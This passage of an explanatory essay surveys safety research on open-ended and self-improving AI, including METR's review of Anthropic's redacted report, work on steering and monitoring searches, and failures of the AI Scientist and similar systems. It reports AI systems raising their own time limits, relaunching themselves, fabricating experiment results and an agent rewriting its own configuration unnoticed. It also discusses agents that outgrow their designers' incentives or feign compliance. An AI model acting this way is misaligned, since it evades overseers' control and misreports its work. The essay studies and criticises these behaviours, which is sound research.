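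Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, including the 80 percent.

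Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

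This argument is reasonable for withholding methods, but it is harder to apply to the overall rate of progress, which gives competitors little practical help. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, criticized Anthropic on this point. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the document said it was plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2, although the company's central estimate was slightly below that and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration.

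In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Clune worried about AI whose workings nobody could understand, but part of the difficulty here is that the company understands more about its progress than it is willing to publish. He called for constant communication with safety researchers, which leaves open what those researchers may tell everyone else.

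### A sudden step or a steeper climb?

Clune described a sudden step, in which capability jumps from one level to another, perhaps in a single experiment. METR's main finding is an acceleration spread over about a year, in which capability kept rising from where it was, but more steeply, so it is not an example of such a step.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an online commentary on the report, that anyone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. He had always doubted this, and he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. His conclusion depends on a small number of recent models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023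 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The index could also underestimate the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Clune was more accurate about surprise. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question closely, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Clune had also expected signs of progress before any sudden step. Signs did appear, but some of the clearest were in the scores of models that only Anthropic could see.

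A step could still come later. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If people are now the slowest part of the process, an AI that could replace them might speed it up abruptly, much as Clune imagined a last ingredient would. Other obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power or data, might then slow the process again. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and had little confidence in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles too.

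## Why do advocates say that creativity and control pull against each other?

Clune's essay had left open what safety research should study. In their 2020 research agenda, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman took up that question for open-ended search in general. They thought one of the larger problems was that the designer influences the result so indirectly. An engineer who builds an image classifier rewards it for classifying images correctly, whereas someone who runs an open-ended search sets up a world and some incentives, then waits to see what comes out. Ecoffet and colleagues compared this person to the regulator of an economy, who can change the rules but doesn't design the products.

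However, tighter rules can also slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues imagined two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, which eventually includes better ways to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which probably makes progress much slower. Ecoffet and colleagues did not claim to know how to get most of the first society's benefits without its risks.

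### Three levels and the gaps between them

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguished three levels at which an open-ended search has something like a goal:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants. It usually includes not hurting anyone, even if nobody writes that down.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue for themselves.

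The advocates' main example is biological evolution. Evolution has no intentions, but they analyze it as if its ideal objective were to create beneficial general intelligence. In this analysis, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, and the agent incentives are human desires, such as those for food and sex.

A gap can open between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, as in specification gaming. In ordinary machine learning, the designer tries to keep this gap small by rewarding something close to the intended result. In evolution the gap was enormous, since bacteria survive and reproduce very well without intelligence, let alone kindness. In open-ended search the gap is deliberate. The experimenter rewards what they guess will drive creativity and hopes that something good will turn up among the many results.

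The agent incentives can also differ from the explicit incentives. Sexual desire led to reproduction for most of human history, but people with birth control can satisfy it without having children. This is goal misgeneralization, and it's hard to detect until the surroundings change. Ecoffet and colleagues also asked whether an evolved agent would be indifferent to being switched off, a question its designer may never have considered.

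Even if a designer explicitly rewarded exactly the right behavior, the agents could still end up with other goals.

### The argument that humans outgrew evolution

AI safety researchers usually treat both gaps as defects. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, for example, use humans and evolution to illustrate misalignment. Ecoffet and colleagues saw something valuable in the same example. Their argument goes roughly like this:

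1. Evolution selected for reproduction, not for the things people now consider most worthwhile.
2. It gave humans the ability to reason because reasoning helped them survive and reproduce.
3. People then used reason to question their own desires and to build cultures with other aims.
4. Love, justice, creativity and serious thought depend on this. A society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would eliminate them as inefficient.
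5. So if an explicit incentive is only a crude substitute for what the designer wants, it may be good for agents to outgrow it.

They went as far as to say that "nearly everything of moral worth" came from humans transcending what evolution selected for.

This conflicts with the usual aim of alignment, which is to give an AI human values and to be wary when its goals drift from those in its training. The standard cautionary example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because that is its goal, even though it may understand that the goal is trivial. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so making the machine smarter would not make it abandon this one. Ecoffet and colleagues accepted that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support, but suggested that alignment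 researchers assume agents are strongly tied to one objective, while open-ended search may produce agents without such strong ties, which may make them better.

A serious problem with the argument is that humans are judging their own values, and they mostly approve of what they have become. With AI, however, people would be in evolution's position. If evolution had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, birth control would have been a failure. Like humans, an AI that outgrew its incentives might regard its new values as a great improvement, and people might have no say.

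Ecoffet and colleagues could reply that the divergence was a success because they gave evolution a different ideal objective, beneficial general intelligence, but they chose that objective already knowing how evolution had turned out. An agent can depart from a crude incentive in many ways, few of which lead to what its designer wanted. Reflection has led people both to abolish slavery and to adopt ideologies that killed millions.

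Something would have to steer agents in the right direction, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that moral reasoning might. If moral realism is true, meaning that some ethical claims are objectively correct, intelligent agents might reason their way to the same morals as humans. They acknowledged that philosophers dispute moral realism. Even if it is true, an agent would have to care about moral truth as well as discover it, and the orthogonality thesis gives little reason to expect that it would care.

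The conflict with alignment is also smaller than it first appears. Alignment researchers don't want an AI to follow a bad incentive faithfully either. Both sides want agents that serve the ideal objective, but they disagree about whether to close the gaps or hope that one gap makes up for the other. The argument does work in a more modest form, which is that a designer who can't write down a good objective shouldn't want an agent fanatically devoted to a bad one. But this supports building agents that people can correct rather than agents that revise their values on their own.

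Some of the paper's own examples suggest that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterward. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But the foxes didn't know what the breeders wanted and couldn't pretend to be tame, as an intelligent agent might. People have also done badly at intervening in whole ecosystems. Australia imported cane toads to control a pest, and the toads did great ecological damage without reducing the pest.

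### Would a second run end the same way?

Ecoffet and colleagues said they had "few confident recommendations" for making open-ended search safe, and proposed a list of experiments instead. They said the problem was complex and little studied, and that much of the evidence could be read either way. They could not say whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved productively.

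One experiment would measure how predictable an open-ended search is. A researcher runs the search for a fixed time, saves its state, and starts many copies from that state, each with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's "random" choices). If the copies end up in similar places, their shared history had largely settled the outcome, but if they end up far apart, the outcome depended on later accidents. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a similar thought experiment. He asked what would happen if one replayed the tape of life, and doubted that human-level intelligence would evolve again.

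The closest recent experiment is in Ferguson and Lalejini's *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026). They evolved programs to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only 3 of 1,000 populations produced a perfect solution within 200 generations. For each of these three, they reran evolution 100 times from every generation before the solution appeared, using new random seeds. They used the share of reruns that succeeded to estimate how likely success had been at that generation.

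In one population, the chance of success jumped from 1 percent to 40 percent in generation 39, though the best program's score didn't change. The solution appeared only in generation 75. In another, the chance jumped from 5 to 62 percent while the best score rose by one percentage point. In the third, the chance sometimes fell substantially as evolution continued.

This makes it hard to monitor an open-ended search by watching its scores, because the decisive change can happen well before anything visible improves. The replays did detect the change, but Ferguson and Lalejini point out that running them takes longer than letting the original run finish, so replays cannot provide a warning during the run. They also reveal little about outcomes that have never occurred, including those that safety researchers worry about most. The experiment tested the method that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed,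 but it used small programs with a fixed goal, not the systems they had in mind, and it did not address safety.

Systems built on language models can be harder to replay. *AgentGA* (2026) describes agents that evolve solutions in code and explains that nobody can replay a run from a random seed, because the system doesn't set one. The paper includes a diagram of how small early differences could send two runs in different directions, but labels it "schematic, not measured". Researchers could still do the forking experiment on such a system, because the experiment requires only a saved state.

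Two other experiments give evidence about predictability without forking a run. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat all the earlier ones in its run. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the programs' behavior became more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. Ecoffet and colleagues had speculated that open-ended search might have "attractors", outcomes it tends to return to, and this looks like one. But the effect was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs, so it would not help much in predicting a single run.

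In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a language model to alter a small program, then to alter the result, and so on for 300 steps, keeping every valid change. In 87 percent of these chains, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared in the chain. Conventional random mutation did not converge in a comparable way. Such a search is easier to predict, mainly because it has stopped being creative. A system that also selects for novelty might do better, since Gurkan and colleagues deliberately left selection out.

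### Steering a search away from forbidden results

Being able to predict a search does not by itself let researchers control it, so Ecoffet and colleagues proposed training a controller, a program that receives an exact description of the ideal objective and chooses the explicit incentives. It might decide which creatures breed in a simulated world. The researchers would then check whether the resulting agents did what the ideal objective required, and adjust the controller if they did not. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested varying the conditions of a search widely to look for simpler ways to control it.

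The controller experiment assumes that someone has stated the ideal objective perfectly, which is one of the hardest parts of alignment. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged this, and wanted the experiment only to show how far anyone can steer an open-ended search. The experiment would also take a lot of computation, because each choice of incentives requires a new search long enough for its effects to appear. If the controller failed even with a perfectly stated objective, that would be strong evidence against relying on incentives alone.

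Another problem, which they called selective discovery, is how to find wanted results without ever evaluating forbidden ones. This matters because evaluating a result sometimes does damage. For example, a robot may break when it tries out a bad way of walking.

They outlined two benchmarks for this. One would use an existing system that evolves solutions for many categories and keeps the best one in each. The algorithm would receive a list of categories to fill and another list in which it must never find a high-scoring solution. It could control only which solutions reproduce, so it might avoid parents from categories similar in meaning to the forbidden ones. In the simpler benchmark, novelty search would have to discover as many new behaviors as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

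An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose each trial independently has a 0.1 percent chance of landing in the forbidden region. The chance of avoiding it in all 10,000 trials is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005 percent. For a 99 percent chance of avoiding it in all 10,000, the risk per trial would have to be about one in a million.

Real trials aren't independent, because offspring resemble their parents. A search could do much better than this if it stays among safe designs, or much worse if it breeds from designs near the forbidden region. In novelty search, a region the algorithm has never visited also stays new, so the search still rewards designs that reach it.

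A safe search therefore has to identify dangerous options before trying them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) had already provided some evidence that this was possible in a very simple setting. Its model learned from made-up routes through a two-dimensional space, then correctly flagged every unsafe state in a test set without having visited any unsafe states during training.

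*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applied a related idea to robots that learn in the real world. Its algorithm does not add unsafe behaviors to the robot's collection of skills, and training gives safety more weight until the robot reliably stays within its limits. But the algorithm checks whether a state is safe only after the robot has reached it, so the robot can still try a dangerous behavior even though it won't keep it as a skill.

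No one appears to have published a run of the benchmark in its strict form, in which a single forbidden trial counts as failure. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues wrote only that "one could hope to use" safe exploration methods from other areas of machine learning, and Sheth and colleagues later called again for safety benchmarks designed for open-ended AI.

### Leaving the simulation

Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks to come from agents that work well in a simulation and fail in the real world. Testing this directly takes robots, physical obstacle courses and a lot of time. They suggested instead having a search train agents in a crude simulator, then testing the agents in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. With POET, researchers could create the second simulator simply by changing some physical constants in the obstacle courses, or by rebuilding the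 courses in a more realistic physics program.

This proposal needs the fewest resources of any they make and is probably the easiest to carry out. A failure in the second simulator would be more informative than a success, because the test includes only the differences that somebody thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues accepted that it would not fully represent real transfer. The test suits walking robots better than the later systems that write ordinary code.

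### Understanding what a search builds

An open-ended search might produce a new kind of artificial brain. The usual methods for studying neural networks, such as finding which inputs activate a particular part, often require a person to interpret the results and often work only on certain designs. Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that neuroscientists still haven't reverse-engineered the human brain. They wanted methods that could explain an unfamiliar design automatically, but conceded that the task is hard even to define. As a first step, they recommended trying existing methods on agents from current open-ended systems.

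Later work on the website Picbreeder is encouraging. From 2008 to about 2016, visitors to the site bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of mutated versions, each drawn by a small neural network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared these networks with conventionally trained ones and found that their insides were radically different.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) compares a bred network and a conventionally trained one that draw the same skull. Changing one connection in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing connections in the other tends to distort the image without any clear pattern. The bred networks also lost less of what they had already learned when Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained them on part of an image, provided the new material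 fitted how the network was organized.

Clune had expected an AI-GA to produce a more opaque system than the manual path would. In this case an open-ended process produced the more understandable system, probably because visitors kept choosing images whose mutations looked interesting, which favored networks where a small change had a meaningful effect. But this is a toy example, since the networks were small, people could see at a glance what each one did, and people did the selecting. An automated search for intelligent agents would have none of these advantages.

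### Can people do the selecting?

The last proposal would keep people involved throughout. They could choose which agents reproduce, change the incentives during a run, stop an agent that was about to cause harm, or breed the results further afterward. Earlier research had found that human input could make novelty search more efficient, and Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether it could also make the results safer. Because human input is slow and expensive, they suggested training a model of human preferences to guide most of the search.

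*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), a project that involved Clune, used human feedback to learn which differences between results matter to people, then searched for variety of that kind. This made an image generator's output considerably more diverse, but the feedback did not teach the system about safety.

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human visitors with AI models that can interpret both images and text. In each session, a model chose among 15 images at a time for 20 generations, then published one for other models to build on. Earle and colleagues compared the results with 9,758 images from the original site.

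The researchers found the human collection more diverse and evocative, although they described this judgment as instinctive. People also moved between less closely related subjects. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a comparable AI line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car. On one measure of visual variety, the models scored 0.614 with the standard settings and 0.610 when all their actions were random, but they did somewhat better than chance at producing recognizable objects.

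Giving the models a thousand different personalities raised the variety score to 0.665, but it also filled the collection with nondescript, noisy images. Some of these may have been "adversarial", meaning that they exploited flaws in how the models process images. Using a preference model also introduces a difference between what people would choose and what the model chooses, which an open-ended search may exploit. With images, the result is a worse collection. If the same kind of model were selecting agents, it could let through any behavior that it wrongly rated as good.

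## What did the 2024 case for open-ended superintelligence say about safety?

Four years after Ecoffet and colleagues published their research agenda, Hughes and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that superintelligence would have to be open-ended. They defined superintelligence as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They reasoned that an AI limited to what people already know could not reach that level, so a superintelligence would have to keep making its own discoveries. They thought foundation models had provided what was missing and that only a few steps might remain.

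Much of what they wrote about safety depends on how they defined open-endedness.

### A definition based on surprise

The definition involves a system and an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, computer programs or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average error, allowing for randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

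- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at t, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Here is an example with invented errors:

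| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 | Error on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors rise along each row (novelty) and fall down each column (learnability). They could occasionally dip along a row, because novelty requires only that something harder eventually comes along. A finite table can't prove that there will always be something harder, so Hughes and colleagues also defined a version of open-endedness that lasts only for a limited time.

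A television showing only static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns how the noise is distributed and it never gets harder to predict after that. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept surprising expert players, who could study its games and improve. But an average player eventually can't learn anything from the strange moves of its successor, AlphaZero, so AlphaZero stops being open-ended for that player. A superintelligence with a better memory than ours might remain open-ended for itself after people could no longer follow what it was doing. Hughes and colleagues concluded that, for safety, human observers must come first.

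Other researchers have adopted the definition. *ROTATE* (2025), which describes a way to train agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, uses it to argue that its system is open-ended. Sheth and colleagues also use it, although they are much more worried about where open-ended AI could lead.

### Five risks and their remedies

Hughes and colleagues divided the risks into five areas, according to how people and AI create knowledge and pass it to each other.

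The first is AI creation and agency. An open-ended AI might create something dangerous, and the danger is greater if the AI can act immediately. It might also game its measure of success or pursue the wrong goal. Hughes and colleagues hoped to address these risks by borrowing methods for limiting side effects and the safe exploration methods mentioned earlier. These methods were not made for open-ended systems, though. For example, a side-effect penalty discourages an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires, but an open-ended system may have no fixed task to set that limit.

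People also need to understand what the AI creates, at least well enough to judge its significance. Studying the AI's inner workings would take formidable effort in every new subject, so Hughes and colleagues hoped other AI could automate the work. They acknowledged that this second AI would have to keep up with everything the first invented. They also suggested favoring systems designed to explain themselves or to teach people, and cited research on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Nobody had shown that any of these methods could keep up with an open-ended system. According to the 2026 survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, debate and similar defenses weaken as a self-improving model becomes more capable.

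The third area, humans guiding AI creation, comes closest to having a working method. People can choose which results the system builds on, as visitors to Picbreeder did with images. Hughes and colleagues wrote that the system must also bring unexpected and important results to people's attention, but they didn't explain how it would recognize such results. They also cited work on keeping AI agents under human control, which might help if open-ended systems were as easy to direct as ordinary agents. But they said that how to direct an open-ended system effectively, without ending its open-endedness, is an open problem.

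Their recommendations for society were mostly for other people to carry out. They said institutions should think ahead about how new inventions could damage cooperation, prevent runaway feedback like a stock-market flash crash, and be ready to change the rules quickly. They cited David Collingridge, who pointed out that a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to control by the time those effects are clear. They advised finding "a good balance" but didn't say where it lies.

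The last area is emergent risk, where parts that are safe separately cause trouble together. For example, two open-ended systems might interact so that neither remains open-ended, leaving people unable to respond to new challenges. Hughes and colleagues conceded that solutions were "still elusive". They proposed that safety should adapt to failures as they arise, but this describes a goal without a method for reaching it.

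### Do safety and usefulness coincide?

Hughes and colleagues argued in their safety section that a system people can't follow fails even by the standards of open-endedness, because it is no longer open-ended for people once they can't learn from its artifacts. They concluded that understanding these systems is a core problem for making them useful as well as safe. If they were right, developers would have selfish reasons to solve safety problems, which would be very good news.

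By definition, a system that people can no longer learn from is no longer open-ended for them, but it can keep running. It may still be open-ended for itself, as Hughes and colleagues recognized, and it may still be useful to people. An average Go player who can't learn from AlphaZero can still win by copying its moves, and a company could sell AI-designed drugs that worked in trials even if nobody understood why they worked.

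A system can also remain learnable while people understand less and less of it. Here is a second invented table:

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 | Error on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 58 | 68 |
| 3 | 47 | 57 | 67 |
| 4 | 46 | 56 | 66 |

This system meets both conditions too. But in the first table, an observer who has seen four artifacts predicts the next one with an error of 2, and the error will stay at 2 if the pattern continues. In the second table, the error is 46 and will rise to 55 after five artifacts and 64 after six. The observer learns something at every step but still predicts each new artifact less accurately than the last. People might be able to check each new artifact from the first system before using it, but they would soon be approving artifacts from the second without knowing what they were.

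Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how this could happen with AI that designs its own successors. People whose approval is required at each step might stop understanding the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to judges who defer to an opaque program's "high-risk" label when deciding on bail. In the extreme case, he thinks, asking people for feedback would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. A dog can tell its owner whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but it can't help with the bigger decision.

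Some people believe that human intelligence is universal and could eventually understand anything. Conitzer isn't so sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limits of our intuition. Even if they are right, our understanding could come too late if the AI is moving quickly.

Even an artifact that people understand perfectly can be harmful. A system that writes computer viruses would be open-ended if each new virus got past existing defenses in a surprising way, but experts who studied the series got better at predicting the next one. That learnability would help defenders, but it would also help anyone who wanted to write similar viruses. The definition measures only prediction error, so this system and one that composes string quartets could have identical prediction errors.

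Sheth and colleagues therefore added a separate measure of harm, under which an artifact is acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows, is below some threshold. A safety check fails over time if one artifact passes but a later one exceeds the threshold. They write that alignment failure is likewise "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". They also argue that novelty makes harmful outcomes harder to anticipate. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition either, because new string quartets, for example, can keep surprising people without harming anyone.

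Hughes and colleagues could reply that their definition lets the observer choose which features to predict, so people could choose to predict how harmful each artifact will be. Learnability would then mean that they get steadily better at predicting harm. But novelty would mean that there are always later artifacts whose harmfulness is harder to predict, so an early safety check would become less and less reliable.

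The definition doesn't guarantee usefulness either. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) note that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behavior without learning anything that improves its performance. They use a problem similar to choosing among slot machines to show that information can be useless. If there are ten machines, each with a fixed payout, one play could reveal a payout to unlimited decimal places, which in theory is an infinite amount of information. But the player only needs to know which machine to choose, which takes at most about 3.3 bits. Zhu and Van Roy propose counting only the information needed to earn a given reward. Their definition is a better guide to usefulness, but it doesn't account for harm unless someone includes it in the reward.

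The better argument for a link between safety and usefulness is practical. Hughes and colleagues note that a system free to explore all of mathematics might get stuck on obscure theorems, so its users would want to steer it toward interesting results as well as safe ones. Research on steering could therefore serve both purposes. But this argument only gives developers a reason to make a system steerable enough to be useful, and safety may require much more.

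Hughes and colleagues also give an example of a system that was useful and open-ended but unreliable. Researchers found strategies that beat strong Go programs modeled on AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs had become superhuman without learning to counter these strategies, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage."

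### Minimum specifications without a test

Hughes and colleagues wrote that a powerful open-ended system with the problems they listed would not be beneficial, and that they did not believe anyone should try to build one. They called solutions to these problems "minimum specifications," which is a stronger commitment than Clune's advice that scientists take precautions.

Hughes and colleagues did not say how well people must understand a system, how reliably they must be able to direct it, or who should decide whether it meets the specification. A specification normally includes criteria that can be checked, such as the load an elevator must carry. They acknowledged that some of the problems had no known solution. Taken literally, their position implies that nobody should build a powerful open-ended system yet, but they did not draw that conclusion.

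"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" recommends pursuing safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. This is a good reason to study safety on small systems while developing them, but the recommendation doesn't cover what a developer should do if the system becomes powerful before the safeguards are ready. Sheth and colleagues are clearer about the order. They want researchers to address the risks before large-scale deployment, but they don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly.

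Such specifications are hard to write even when people try to make them concrete. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event organized by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of alignment. One condition was that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because participants were imagining very different outcomes.

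### Can safety learn from its failures?

For problems nobody can predict, Hughes and colleagues proposed safety that is "anti-fragile", Nassim Taleb's term for things that get stronger when disturbed. People would monitor the system, respond quickly when something went wrong, and make it safer as a result. They suggested that such problems might be both unavoidable and solvable once they arise. They compared this to the way societies have developed norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. But societies had generations to develop these, and they were governing only humans.

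This approach works well for many technologies. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices. But the approach requires that someone survives the failure, notices it and can fix it.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which Taleb co-wrote, distinguishes ordinary harm from "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. It argues that people can weigh precaution against other considerations when the harm is ordinary, but that precaution should be decisive when ruin is possible, because even a small chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough.

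If each failure of an open-ended system has a 1 percent chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of at least one unrecoverable failure in 100 is about 63 percent. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the chance for the next one, the total chance would stay below 2 percent, however many failures there were. Learning from failures can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but only if the lessons apply to later failures. An open-ended system makes this harder because it keeps producing new things, which may fail in new ways.

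Google DeepMind has since made a similar distinction. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends an "observe and mitigate" strategy for many risks but calls it insufficient for severe harms, which require precaution. The company expects that general AI could pose risks of severe harm.

Failures can also be hard to notice or undo. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that safety problems in self-improving AI can persist through updates, accumulate and pass to later systems. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People didn't notice the change in its behavior for two weeks. They could survive that failure and learn from it, but a more capable system could do a lot of harm in that time.

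Hughes and colleagues were right that no one can foresee every failure. An approach to safety that relies on learning from experience therefore has to limit in advance how much damage a single failure can do. Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting what the system can do in the real world and setting a "complexity budget", a cap on how much each artifact may differ from the last. This budget could keep a system closer to the first table than the second, but someone would still have to work out how to measure the difference and how much of it people can handle.

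## What happened when self-modifying systems were run on real computers?

The builders of The AI Scientist (2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) have described their systems' failures. Both systems write ordinary code and run it on real computers, so they lack the protection that Tierra got from its simulated computer. Jeff Clune worked on both.

### From an idea to a paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described a system that does small machine learning studies from start to finish. A person gives it a working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. The system then goes through four stages:

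1. **Ideas.** A language model proposes studies and scores each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider plans experiments, edits the program and runs it. If the program crashes or runs out of time, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. It takes notes on the results and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.
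3. **Writing.** Aider makes the graphs, fills in a conference template section by section, and looks for papers to cite.
4. **Review.** Another language model scores the paper using a major conference's guidelines. The paper and its review can then go into an archive that the system uses when it looks for new ideas.

Each paper cost less than $15, but most were not very good. In the language-modeling experiments, the most successful of the four models tested turned 52 ideas into 20 finished papers. The automated reviewer gave these an average score of 4.05 and none scored above 5, below the 6 that means "weak accept". The reviewer was also fairly lenient. On real submissions, it accepted 31 percent of the papers that a conference had rejected, compared with an estimated 17 percent for human reviewers.

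Some of the results were false. The system occasionally made up a whole table of experiments it had never run, and a few of its language models scored well only because they could see the text they were supposed to predict. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas.

### What the AI Scientist did to its computers

Lu and colleagues wrote that their code had "minimal direct sandboxing" and reported several things they had not planned:

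- In one run, the system wrote experiment code that launched itself again. The number of running programs grew out of control until a person stepped in.
- In another, it saved a copy of its model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster.
- It occasionally imported software libraries that the researchers did not recognize.

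Sakana AI, the Japanese company that led the project, announced that the system sometimes modified and launched its own script to increase its chance of success. That explanation fits changing the time limit better than it fits the relaunching, which looks more like an ordinary bug because a program that keeps starting new copies of itself never finishes its experiment. Changing the time limit may have been innocent too, since the system's job was to keep editing code until the experiment worked, and it may have treated the limit as just another setting. The computers needed protection whatever the reason, because the system could still fill a disk.

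The lack of restrictions also had benefits. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper from that template, the system caught and fixed the error. Ecoffet and colleagues had worried about this trade-off, in which the same freedom produces both useful and harmful surprises.

Afterward, Lu and colleagues recommended strictly sandboxing the system by running it in a container (which separates a program from the rest of the computer), blocking internet access except to the paper database, and capping storage. The storage cap would have prevented the terabyte of saved models. A container would have stopped the runaway copies only if it also limited the number of programs or the memory they could use. A container can't protect a time limit in code the system can edit, so that limit has to be enforced from outside. None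 of these measures would have stopped the system from inventing results.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat different account in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising AI behaviors that Clune co-wrote. They say the AI Scientist worked in a "controlled sandbox" with a two-hour limit, which it tried to raise to four hours. Both accounts could be true if the team ran poorly protected code inside some outer container. But the copies still multiplied and the files still piled up, so that container can't have controlled much.

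### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

Their system keeps an archive of coding agents. Each agent is a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The archive starts with one simple agent and grows by repeating these steps:

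1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best odds, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent looks through the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and in one of the experiments the best agents went on to a total of 200.
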